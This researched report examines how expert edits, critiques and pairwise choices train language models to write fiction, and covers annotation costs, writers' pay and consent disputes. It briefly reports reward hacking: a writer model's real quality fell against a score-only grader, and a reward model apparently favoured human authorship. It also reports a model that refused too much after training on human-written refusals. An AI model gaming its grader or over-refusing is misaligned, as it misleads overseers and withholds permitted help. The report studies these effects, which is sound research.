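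To set an upper bound, they trained the writer model directly on Opus's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded stories. This raised its average score by 39 points. When an untrained Qwen grader supplied the scores instead, the writer achieved 8% of that gain. With a grader trained on critiques, it achieved about 80% of the gain using up to 20 times fewer Opus judgements than direct training, and the full gain using a third as many.

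When the grader was trained on scores alone, the writing model's real quality began to fall within 200 steps, and did so again after every update. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores with the same amount of data, so the critiques apparently contained nearly everything the grader needed.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to pay writers to explain their judgments, but it doesn't compare critiques with pairwise labels. The scores of two stories already show which is preferred and by how much, so one might expect pairwise labels to do no better than scores. However, Opus's scores for the same story varied by four or five points, and a direct comparison might have been steadier. One grader also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately, so some of the difference between them may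 come from the reasoning rather than the content of the critiques.

Opus also did the final evaluation. Its instructions told it to dislike clichés, philosophical musings and overwrought writing, and the writing model learned to produce stories that Opus rated highly. No human reader judged the stories. Even the successful version that used the fewest critiques needed 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update. Those critiques covered far more text than LAMP's writers edited, since each story was about five times as long as a LAMP paragraph. With smaller batches, training initially reduced the grader's agreement with Opus.

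### The case for choosing

A pairwise label applies to whole texts. A reader can prefer one story for its ending, or because the other is tiresomely smooth, without having to identify a faulty passage. Expert readers agree reasonably well about such choices. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with MFA training compared whole excerpts, and their agreement was 0.41 on writing quality and 0.58 on how well an excerpt matched an author's style. General readers barely agreed on quality, at 0.08. Much of the poor reputation of preference labels may come from who usually supplies them. If so, a developer could hire writers and still just ask them which text is better.

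Annotators can label pairs without being good at rewriting. Plenty of good editors and critics would write mediocre replacement sentences, and a model trained on their edits would learn from those sentences. Someone who picks the better of two drafts may pick wrongly but can't make either draft worse, whereas an editor can, partly because people who are asked for corrections tend to make them. In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, annotators left 26% of sentences alone when marking errors but only 0.3% when correcting them, and some of the sentences they corrected had already been fine.

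The model can also already write both drafts, so training only has to make one more likely than the other. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model to refuse unsafe requests. When the developers used refusals written by people as the preferred answers, the model started refusing too much and forgot other things it had learned, because the wording was so unlike its own. Refusals the model had written itself caused neither problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues likewise found that Llama learned more from choices between its own answers than from choices between other models' answers.

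Line edits share some of this advantage, since most of an edited paragraph is still the model's own writing. Inventive edits lose it. A model is unlikely to write the sentence about the black boyfriend from a prompt that doesn't mention one, however many times it is sampled, so it may learn little from that edit except to be more surprising.

When a machine wrote both drafts in a pair, a reward model also can't rely on recognising human authorship instead of quality, as WQRM may have done. *StoryAlign* reports a related problem. When its reward model trained on direct comparisons between human and machine stories, it often learned the difference very quickly and then performed poorly.

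Choices are also easier to collect in bulk. The *StoryAlign* dataset has about 100,000 pairs of stories, mostly gathered automatically, and Fein and colleagues paid nothing for their Reddit votes. Quantity matters more when the model keeps changing, because old feedback may describe faults the model no longer has. Ye and Benton had to consult their expert repeatedly, which is easier if the expert only has to choose.

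Researchers disagree about whether choosing between two texts is more reliable than scoring each one. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models to write creatively, argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without something to compare it with. The two LAMP writers whose median scores were 7 and 2 are an example. But Berger and colleagues cite earlier research on translation in which five-point ratings were more reliable than choices. People have trouble choosing when one translation is more fluent and the other more faithful, and stories can differ in even more ways. Berger and colleagues think corrections avoid this problem, because an editor who rewrites a sentence knows which version is meant to be better.

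The main weakness of pairwise labels is that both drafts may have the same fault. If writers picked from five or ten drafts, the drafts would be more likely to differ in a useful way, but the writers would have more to read.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to compare professional writers' edits of creative prose with the same writers' choices between drafts as training data, given equal time and the same model. The experiment would not be very difficult. LAMP can't supply the data as it stands, because it has only one draft per instruction and the drafts come from 2024 models, but its software and list of faults could be reused.

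At LAMP's pace, writers would need about 117 hours to edit 1,000 paragraphs. If choosing between two paragraphs took three minutes, the same writers could make more than 2,300 choices in that time. For a third group of drafts, they could make a choice and explain it in a sentence, since CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed little extra time to give reasons. A language model would edit a fourth group on its own.

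The judging would need more care than it has usually had. A study needs about 190 independent comparisons to have a good chance of detecting that readers prefer one model's stories 60% of the time, and about 780 if they prefer them 55% of the time. The readers should include both writers who have never edited for the project and ordinary fiction readers, because a model could easily please only one group.

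It would also be worth having some writers choose between two drafts and then edit the one they chose, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3. They could choose the draft with the better premise and then improve its sentences. Scheurer and colleagues got better results by combining choices with comments, which is some reason to expect this to work better than choosing or editing alone, if the writers can judge and edit enough drafts in the same 117 hours.

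## What expert edits cost, and who supplies them

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid LAMP's writers $100 for each three-hour batch of 25 paragraphs, or about $33 an hour. That is $4 a paragraph, or about 50 cents an edit, with seven or eight edits in each paragraph. Pay for all 1,057 paragraphs came to roughly $4,200.

The eight writers in the earlier study, who named the faults, earned less per paragraph but more per hour. Each received $75 for 25 drafts and finished within two hours, which is $3 a draft and at least $37.50 an hour. They made about eight edits per draft, so an edit cost less than 40 cents.

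The edits behind these averages differ greatly in what a trainer gets for the money. Changing "began to drift" to "drifted" takes a few seconds, while the writer who added "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black" had to invent a fact about the characters. Both edits cost the same because the writers earned $100 per batch, however many edits they made. Flat pay also gives a tired writer a reason to leave a doubtful phrase alone, since making fewer edits takes less time.

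### Why a ranking can cost more than an edit

In the 2025 test of machine-edited paragraphs, Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank the texts in ten sets of three. That is $10 per set, two and a half times the cost of one edited paragraph.

Judging prose may be easier than rewriting it, but a judge still has to read every version. The three versions of the story about the father and the first novel total about 700 words, more than three times the length of an average LAMP draft. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers, as long as LAMP's writers took to edit a paragraph. At the same hourly wage, the choice would cost as much as the edit.

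The $10 for ranking and the $4 for editing are not strictly comparable. Ranking three texts produces three pairwise preferences, at $3.33 each, while editing a paragraph produces one preference plus the marked spans, the new wording and the fault categories. Ranking also required more reading, so at the lengths given above it paid writers about 1.4 cents per word read, compared with 2 cents for editing.

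The writers may also have earned more per hour for ranking than for editing. At LAMP's hourly rate, the $10 paid for each ranking would cover 18 minutes, which is enough time to read 700 words several times. The rankings also served a different purpose, which was to test a finished system. Three writers ranked each of the 100 sets, for a total of about $3,000. Someone testing a system needs reliable answers to a few questions and can pay more for each answer than someone collecting training data.

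### A hundred thousand paragraphs

At LAMP's rates, 100,000 edited paragraphs would cost $400,000 and take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. LAMP's 18 writers, who edited 1,057 paragraphs in two and a half months, would need almost 20 years at the same pace.

The estimate assumes that the drafts still average 205 words, that one writer edits each, and that writers work at the same speed and pay rate on a project 95 times larger. It leaves out recruitment, software, checking and any supplier's fee. If three writers edited every draft, as they did for the 50 shared ones in LAMP, pay alone would be $1.2 million.

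That is a lot for a university laboratory, but not for a large AI company. Dzieza (2026) reports in The Verge that AI companies have together spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what counts as good work in their fields. Finding enough writers could be harder than paying them. LAMP's writers edited 59 paragraphs each on average, and at that rate the larger project would need about 1,700 people with similar training. Fewer writers could each edit more, but the repetition already left some of LAMP's writers feeling robotic.

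### Cheaper substitutes

Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that expert editing may not scale to large volumes of text. Having writers mark faults without fixing them could save money. Translation researchers have tried this, and in a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, marking the errors in a sentence took about a fifth as long as correcting them. If the same ratio held for LAMP, marking would cost 80 cents a paragraph, or $80,000 for 100,000 paragraphs.

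The saving would probably be smaller, because a writer has to read the whole paragraph and decide what is wrong with it either way. If that takes three of the seven minutes, marking costs about $1.70. The trainer also has to use a model's replacement wording instead of the writer's, and professional writers liked the model's less in the 2024 test.

Models repair some faults well, such as purple prose and explanations tacked onto the end of a sentence. A sensible compromise would be for writers to mark those faults and rewrite only the passages that need a new detail. Missing detail accounts for a small share of LAMP's edits, so this could save writers much of the typing while keeping the edits that models are worst at.

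Edits that users make anyway cost nothing in wages. But users stop when the text is good enough for their purposes, and they may only be fixing a date or adding some news. Most are not writing literary fiction, and few can judge prose as well as a novelist can.

Learning from users also reduces their privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can contain sensitive personal information. Edits can be just as revealing. If the narrator of the Miyako's paragraph were a real user, the most useful edit would also be the most private, because it mentions the mother's death.

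The third substitute is a model that imitates an expert. The examples in Chakrabarty and colleagues' editing prompts contain 175 edits in total, which would cost about $90 at LAMP's average price. With those examples, the model could edit any number of paragraphs. Claude's critiques needed only five examples from writers.

A developer who uses a model to supply edits depends on what the model can produce and on its judgments of quality, which may favour machine prose, as GPT-4o's did. The model can do most of the work, but the developer still has to pay writers to check whether its judgments match theirs.

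### Who hires writers

Large AI companies often recruit trainers through middlemen. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which present themselves as a kind of Uber for AI trainers. They pay some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors hundreds of dollars an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists underemployed writers and other creative workers among these workers, alongside professionals facing layoffs and new graduates who can't find jobs.

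Nieman Lab interviewed several journalists who were already doing such work on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, for *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025). Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, worked nearly full time for about $35 an hour. Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter in California, earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. Cory Clark, a reporter and photographer in Philadelphia, had stopped looking for new freelance assignments to work for Outlier, then ran short of projects there and had to find another part-time job.

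Much of this work is unlike the editing done for LAMP. Partika read anonymised chatbot conversations and rated the answers against a list of criteria, and everyone Nieman Lab spoke to described doing a lot of fact-checking. Scale AI's spokesperson praised journalists' writing and comprehension, but the company mostly used those skills to grade answers.

The worker at the start of Dzieza's article, who asked to be called Katya, did something closer to writing. Katya had moved from freelance journalism to content marketing, then lost that work to ChatGPT. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led Katya to Mercor, where an AI conducted the interview. Katya joined several hundred people who invented questions for a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed detailed criteria for judging other answers, a kind of critique written in advance. Each task took hours.

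Katya's first project stopped after two days and never resumed, while Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) describes a similar experience in *I Work in Hollywood*, with 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. Fowler gained and lost places on seven projects between February and April 2026 alone. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

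Some AI companies recruit writers directly. Gizmodo's *xAI Wants to Hire Award-Winning Writers* reports that xAI, then the developer of the chatbot Grok, offered $40 to $125 an hour. xAI's job listing, *Writing Specialist*, required novelists to meet at least two of several conditions, including contracts with major publishers, sales of more than 50,000 copies, ten short stories in leading magazines and recognition from major awards. The A.V. Club's *xAI is hiring the world's most overqualified "AI writing" babysitters* mocked the idea that such writers would work for $40 an hour.

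By November 2026 the company developing Grok was SpaceXSI, and its terms had changed. For its *AI Tutor, Writing* job, SpaceXSI requires five years of professional writing or an equivalent record, and lists awards and novel deals only as advantages. The six-month temporary post pays $35 to $75 an hour, with health insurance and sick leave for eligible US staff. The top rate is 40% lower than before, perhaps because the company no longer insists on celebrated authors. The duties include using the company's software to "label, annotate, and refine AI-generated text", which is the closest match to LAMP among these jobs.

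The table shows what the 100,000 paragraphs would cost at these rates, assuming writers everywhere take as long per paragraph as LAMP's did. The last row is based on a comment Fowler saw in a screenwriters' Facebook group in early 2025.

| Where the rate comes from | Hourly pay | Cost per paragraph | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Partika's projects on Outlier | $17–20 | $2.04–2.40 | $204,000–240,000 |
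| LAMP | $33 | $4.00 | $400,000 |
| SpaceXSI, 2026 | $35–75 | $4.20–9.00 | $420,000–900,000 |
| xAI, earlier listing | $40–125 | $4.80–15.00 | $480,000–1.5 million |
| Mercor, by one writer's account | $150 | $18.00 | $1.8 million |

LAMP's writers earned more than some journalists on Outlier but close to the minimum that SpaceXSI offers. Advertised pay varies just as widely across the industry. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertisements open to US residents on December 4, 2026, and found that, for a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. A screenwriter described the work to Dzieza as "the gig economy to the very extreme". People like Katya and Fowler may have no work the following week, so they can earn much less than the advertised rates suggest.

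### Working for an unnamed client

Katya never learned whose model the work was for. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody explained the project's purpose. Yet Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer. Like most of the workers Dzieza interviewed, Katya asked for a pseudonym for fear of retaliation.

Companies have ordinary reasons for some of this secrecy, since a rival could learn what a model is being trained to do from a list of criteria for good answers. But writers who don't know the client can't decide whether they want to help it, and they can't easily build a reputation on the work. In its earlier listing, xAI threatened to reject and permanently bar applicants who relied on claims covered by a nondisclosure agreement, so a writer who had spent a year confidentially correcting another company's model could not have cited that work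 as experience.

LAMP's writers knew more about the work they were doing. In the first study, the researchers explained on a video call that the texts were machine-written, and they promised to pay the writers whether or not they finished. The researchers' institution had no formal ethics board, but an internal team reviewed the study. The published data identifies the writers only as W1 to W18, which protects their privacy but gives them no public credit for their edits.

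### Training a replacement

Many writers object to the work itself, whatever it pays. Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, posted a recruiter's message from Outlier online and described it as an offer of money to help make journalism jobs obsolete. The newsletter fourthestateweekly, in *Journalists Are Training AI to Replace Editorial Staff*, begs reporters to refuse such offers and move into public relations or teaching. It reports that the US lost about 6,900 news jobs in the year to December 2025, and that some reporters earned more from AI training than they had at traditional outlets.

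People who accept the work often share the worry that AI will replace them. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and people to its fuel. A video editor quoted by Futurism joked about training AI to take the job someday.

In February 2025, McCanna told Nieman Lab that the work had shown how much models still need people, and that models would not write like humans for "a really, really long time". Expert readers have since preferred fine-tuned models' imitations of acclaimed authors to those by trained writers, which is evidence against that prediction.

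Clark expects AI to arrive as a tool or a replacement "one way or another", and in the meantime the work helps to pay the rent. This answer holds however good the models are, and it is hard to fault as a defence of one person's choice. LAMP used only 18 writers, so a developer would hardly notice one refusal. Even a large boycott might fail if a few dozen capable writers ignored it, and developers can fine-tune a model on an author's published books without hiring the author.

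If $4,200 worth of edits can train a reward model and an editing model, an hour of a good editor's time may be worth far more to a developer than $33, so writers could perhaps ask for more. But individual writers have little power to negotiate while so many others need the money.

### Consent and the 2026 backlash

Writers who edit a model's prose for a fee have agreed to that work, but the model may have been trained on books without their authors' consent. NPR's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025) describes contract clauses that some authors now use to try to keep their books out of training data, as well as fears that publishers will replace editorial staff with AI tools. These clauses do not stop a book's copy-editor from selling line edits to an AI company.

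Writers' organisations can't safely give consent on their members' behalf either. According to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), the UK's Society of Authors withdrew from a charter on the ethical use of AI less than two weeks after helping to launch it, because members complained that nobody had consulted them.

The anger over consent extended to thirteen authors who had tried out Google's story-writing tool, Wordcraft, in 2022. According to Miller, each had eight weeks to write a story, using the tool as much or as little as they liked, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Google published the stories with a paper. On August 6, 2026, the author Lily Lachance posted a link to the project, accused the thirteen of helping to legitimise a "plagiarism machine" and promised never to read them again. Others circulated the names and threatened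 boycotts, and some people began calling the authors "The Shameful 13". The participants Miller asked would not say what Google had paid them.

Several participants replied that they had not understood what they were joining. Eugenia Triantafyllou thought the tool was like the name generators fantasy writers already used, and did not know its model had been trained on copyrighted texts. Triantafyllou would refuse a similar study today. Another author said Google had not explained how the technology worked. Wole Talabi came away hating machine prose after seeing "how the sausage was made".

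Ignorance is a reasonable but incomplete defence for taking part in 2022. Google's paper reported that several participants were seriously concerned about where the tool's suggestions came from, and one, Allison Parrish, searched the web to check that they were not plagiarised. Vajra Chandrasekera, a novelist and former magazine editor, thought taking part had been a mistake but did not blame anyone who no longer supported AI. Lincoln Michel, who teaches creative writing, recalled that most people were paying little attention to language models at the time. Even in November 2023, when the *New Yorker* published a story that Sheila Heti had written with a language model, it met mostly with curiosity.

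Ken Liu, one of the thirteen, had given a different kind of answer at a writers' conference earlier in 2026, before the backlash began. PEN America reports that Liu urged people to distinguish AI as a technology from AI as an industry, so that they could criticise Google or OpenAI and still value what they learn about human writing from language models. That distinction is hard for a paid annotator to maintain, because the industry pays the wages and the edits usually train only one company's model. LAMP is a partial exception because anyone can study or use its data, although researchers at the software company Salesforce led the project.

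Writers who sign up now can't claim they didn't know, as the participants in 2022 did. Those with a loyal readership also have more to lose than recent graduates. Developers may therefore find it easiest to hire people like LAMP's writers, most of them young and early in their careers, even when they would prefer established novelists. Confidentiality might persuade some novelists to take part, but then nobody outside the company could check who made the edits.

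## What line edits leave uncorrected

Even a skilled editor starts with a machine-written draft and keeps most of it. This limits how much an edited paragraph can differ from machine prose.

### How far an edit gets from its draft

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a 2026 University of Maryland study by Baumler, Bao and colleagues, measured that distance with 81 people who were not professional writers. Each person chose six kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters, and wrote two of them alone. For the other four, they listed some details, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft. They then had to spend at least two minutes editing each draft to sound more like themselves.

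The researchers compared styles using a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same author get similar lists. Editing made the drafts more similar to each person's unassisted writing, by 0.55 standard deviations, and less similar to machine-written text, by 0.41. But the edited drafts were still closer to machine text than to the same person's unassisted writing, by 1.43 standard deviations.

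A person's edited drafts also resembled other people's edited drafts more than that person's own unassisted texts. People made different changes but tended to leave the same things alone. As a group, the edited texts varied more than the machine drafts but less than the texts people wrote by themselves. Editing by many different writers may therefore only partly keep machine prose from becoming uniform.

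The participants mostly didn't notice. They rated their edited drafts as no less true to their own style than their unassisted texts, and 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit a draft in future than write alone. Some cut flowery language. One person, for example, had a draft that praised someone's spirit and boundless generosity, and shortened the description to "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own.

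Professional writers would probably have corrected more. LAMP's writers also had a different aim, to improve the prose rather than to sound like themselves. The program may detect habits that no reader would notice, and Baumler and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the effect of editing, because they compared edited texts with unassisted texts of a different kind, such as vows with an apology. Still, people can't correct what they don't notice, and a model trained to imitate the edited version also learns whatever they missed.

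A trainer could repeat the process by having writers edit the output of a model already trained on edits. But Misra and colleagues' guarantee of progress requires that an editor have some chance of turning a draft into the best possible text in a single edit, and a line editor has almost no chance of doing that for a story with the wrong plot.

### When the material is at fault

Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to find out how much of the trouble with machine prose comes from its content. They took 50 passages by award-winning authors and prepared a short and a long prompt for each. The short prompts averaged 30 words. The long ones averaged 180 and were often more than half as long as the paragraph they asked for. One short prompt describes a family Christmas and ends with "the complex dynamics of grief and blended identities", a phrase with almost no concrete detail for a model to use.

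WQRM then scored the results. With short prompts, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With long prompts, three then-new models (GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached about 7.0. The median was 8.6 for MFA students working from the long prompts and 8.9 for the award-winning authors' own passages.

WQRM may have scored the human writers highly simply because it had learned to give high scores to human writing. The version used in this test had trained on 180 human paragraphs with scores fixed in advance at 7.5 or 10, and five writers from the test dataset had written 100 of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues see the high scores as evidence that WQRM can generalise, but this training makes that evidence weak.

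The comparison between short and long prompts is more useful because a machine wrote the text in both cases. The extra material in the long prompts raised the newest models' median scores by at least 0.4 points, and possibly by much more, depending on where in the range they started. For comparison, a single writer's edit raised the score of a LAMP paragraph by about 0.2 points.

The long prompts described what was in the published passages, so the passages' authors had already invented the details. LAMP's writers supplied the same kind of detail when they added a dead mother or a 22% tip. An editor can add one or two such details to a paragraph, but if it needs 150 words of them, writing a new paragraph would be easier.

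### Differences in the story itself

A 205-word paragraph has no room for a subplot, so LAMP can't show whether machine stories lack subplots. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues studied whole stories, which averaged about 4,750 words. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. People checked 240 of these answers and mostly agreed with them.

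The researchers then trained a classifier on the answers to 257 questions unrelated to style. It scored 93.2% at distinguishing human stories from machine stories, where 100% means no mistakes. The table shows some of the differences, with a rough judgement of whether an editor could change each one without rewriting the story.

| Feature of the story | Machine | Human | Within reach of a line edit? |
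|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% | Often, by deletion |
| Emotion appears as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% | Yes, phrase by phrase |
| Emotion is named outright | 8% | 29% | Yes, phrase by phrase |
| The story names specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% | Yes, by adding a name |
| The ending brings understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% | Sometimes, by cutting the end |
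| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% | Rarely |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% | No |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% | No |

The two rows about emotion complicate the classroom advice to "show, don't tell". A human author might write that a character felt afraid, while the models tend to describe a tight chest and a cold sweat. The LAMP writer who replaced unease in the pit of a man's stomach with "heightening unease" still named the feeling, but brought the sentence closer to what published authors do.

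Editing Gemini's stories with the LAMP procedure lowered the classifier's score only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A model made the edits, and a professional writer might have cut more of the stories' morals. But neither would have added a subplot by rewriting marked phrases.

The limitation is more serious in training than in editing. A draft and its edited version tell the same story, so comparing them can't teach a model whether the story was worth telling. As Geng and colleagues found with headings, a model learns little about a trait that both texts in a pair share. It could therefore train on many line edits without learning to try another plot or a less comforting ending.

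Not every difference in *StoryScope* is a fault, however. For example, 67% of the human stories break the fourth wall, against 39% of the machine stories, but few readers would think less of a story that doesn't. The researchers had GPT-5.1 look for features that would tell the sources apart, whether or not those features made the fiction better. In 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, Jenna Russell, who was also an intern at the AI-detection company Pangram, said the project grew out of a hope of eventually separating human ideas from machine-generated ones. Many of the human stories were also famous ones from popular anthologies, a hard standard for any writer to meet.

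Russell and colleagues also found that the human stories were more varied. Their spread around their own average was 22% wider than a typical model's. A shared prompt could explain some of the likeness between models, and Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the same stories to examine this. The study measures how much two models' stories differ when the prompts are similar but not identical, and how much they differ when the prompt is the same, then computes

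index = (difference with similar prompts − difference with the same prompt) / difference with similar prompts

Differences of 0.50 and 0.30, for example, would give an index of 0.40. The actual index averaged 0.409 across seven aspects of narrative. When Sedaghat Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a very close match elsewhere in the collection, the average fell to 0.250.

The models' stories are therefore more alike when they share a prompt, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Two human writers who shared a prompt would presumably also write more similar stories. *StoryScope* can't show how much more similar, because it has only one human story per prompt, and that story was written before the prompt. It is still unclear how much of the sameness a better-trained model could avoid.

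### Habits that come and go

The models that wrote LAMP's drafts date from 2024, and newer models write differently in some ways. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write up to ten essays each and counted the em dashes. GPT-4o, one of the models behind LAMP, used 4.12 per 1,000 words. The later GPT-4.1 used 10.62, and GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, while two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

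A developer who paid writers to remove dashes from GPT-4.1's prose would have been fixing a problem that OpenAI had largely solved by GPT-5.4 and that Meta's models never had. Sometimes an instruction is enough to remove most dashes. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without headings or lists, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to 0.19 dashes per 1,000 words, though GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.10. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words after being told not to use any.

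Vocabulary changes too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words associated with AI in papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022. By 2026, seven of those 11 were rarer than before the rise, and "delve" had also declined from its 2024 peak. Two broader changes, denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, had not reversed. The paper's explanation is that the words became notorious and newer models used them less, while researchers kept using AI to write. Some authors may also have deleted them by hand.

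Training can also introduce new habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward tended to favour answers that mentioned creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably partly because the model's own answers were reused as training data.

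A list of faults drawn up in 2024 would not have included goblins. The "galactic" stories that Baldo and colleagues got arose in a similar way, from training against a reward model, and a model trained against WQRM could easily pick up a different habit.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often again. The company then added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to avoid them. Compiling the list of creature words also took some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

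A program can compile such lists automatically. In one published configuration, *Antislop* (2025) first bans up to 1,000 two- and three-word phrases that a model overuses compared with human writing, and it can then train the model with DPO. A developer could repeat this for each new model without hiring a writer. But a model that avoids the banned phrases can still write the same kind of sentence in other words. In the 2024 editing test, the model that changed a "quiet testament" to "a reminder" would have satisfied such a ban without improving the sentence.

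The closest evidence on what happens after training suppresses a list of bad habits comes from Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, in which the writing model mostly shifted to other bad habits that the added training pairs didn't target. This is one experiment in a different genre, but it suggests that the approach works best when someone keeps updating the list.

Needless explanation seems to be the most persistent fault that LAMP's writers complained about. It was about as common in LAMP's better drafts as in the worse ones, and it still appears in the stories by 2026 models in *StoryScope*. This comparison is indirect, since nobody seems to have had professional writers edit fiction by 2026 models in the same way. At LAMP's rates, a new set of edits would cost about $4,200 in wages, so a large developer could easily afford one for every major model.

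### Training on an author's books

Some of these habits disappear without any edits. Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the excerpts from the descriptions.

In the blind comparisons of excerpts of up to 450 words, the MFA-trained judges preferred the human imitation in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only instructions and examples. After this fine-tuning, they preferred the models' imitation in 62% of pairs. The judges had written the human imitations, but they never judged their own.

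These percentages count the majority verdict of three judges on each pair, which makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each judge independently picked the machine's text 58% of the time, the majority would pick it about 62% of the time. The November 2026 version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a related preprint, analyses individual judgements instead. It estimates that, after fine-tuning, MFA-trained readers picked the machine's text for writing quality 58% of the time, with a confidence interval of roughly 52% to 63%. Before fine-tuning, the same readers picked it only about a quarter of the time, so the change is large even though the final preference is modest.

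The preprint also gives results for each author, and the fine-tuned model was ahead on quality for 28 of the 30. But those results pool all the readers, and each pair had 21 general readers and only three with MFA training, so the results mostly reflect the taste of general readers.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed the traces of machine writing along with the clichés. Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose an excerpt if Pangram rated it as more machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship, so most of what those readers disliked was something else. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

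In an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, the model fine-tuned on her novels wrote of an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own", and an expert judge quoted the sentence with approval. A writer editing a LAMP draft might well have marked the same sentence as purple prose. A model trained on Robinson's novels learns how she uses ornament, instead of learning to avoid it in general as it would from edits.

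The experts' verdicts are also open to question. After the researchers told the writers which texts were machine-written, one writer worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. The same doubt applies to LAMP's edits, which depend on the taste of similar writers.

The median computing cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author, with a range of $25 to $276. This is far less than the roughly $4,200 that LAMP's writers earned, but it excludes the price of the e-books and the years that the authors and their editors spent on them. The $4,200 also excludes the cost of training a model on the edits. Within the range tested, imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more text to train on.

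None of this shows that books are better training data than edits. Neither book study compares the two directly, although a comparison was possible because Chakrabarty and colleagues had also fine-tuned GPT-4o on LAMP's edits. The tasks also differed, since each fine-tuned copy imitated one known author, while an editing model has to improve a draft in no particular author's style. Someone who wants a model to write a plain travel article has no obvious author to train it on.

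The law may also restrict the method. The preprint argues that fine-tuning a model on one author's copyrighted books to imitate that author should not count as fair use in the United States. A developer who buys line edits from willing writers at least has permission to use the edits.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that excerpts this short may not reflect plot, character development or structure. The prompts specified what happened in each excerpt, so neither the models nor the human writers had to invent a story. And because the researchers cut the books into short pieces for training, no training example contained a complete plot.
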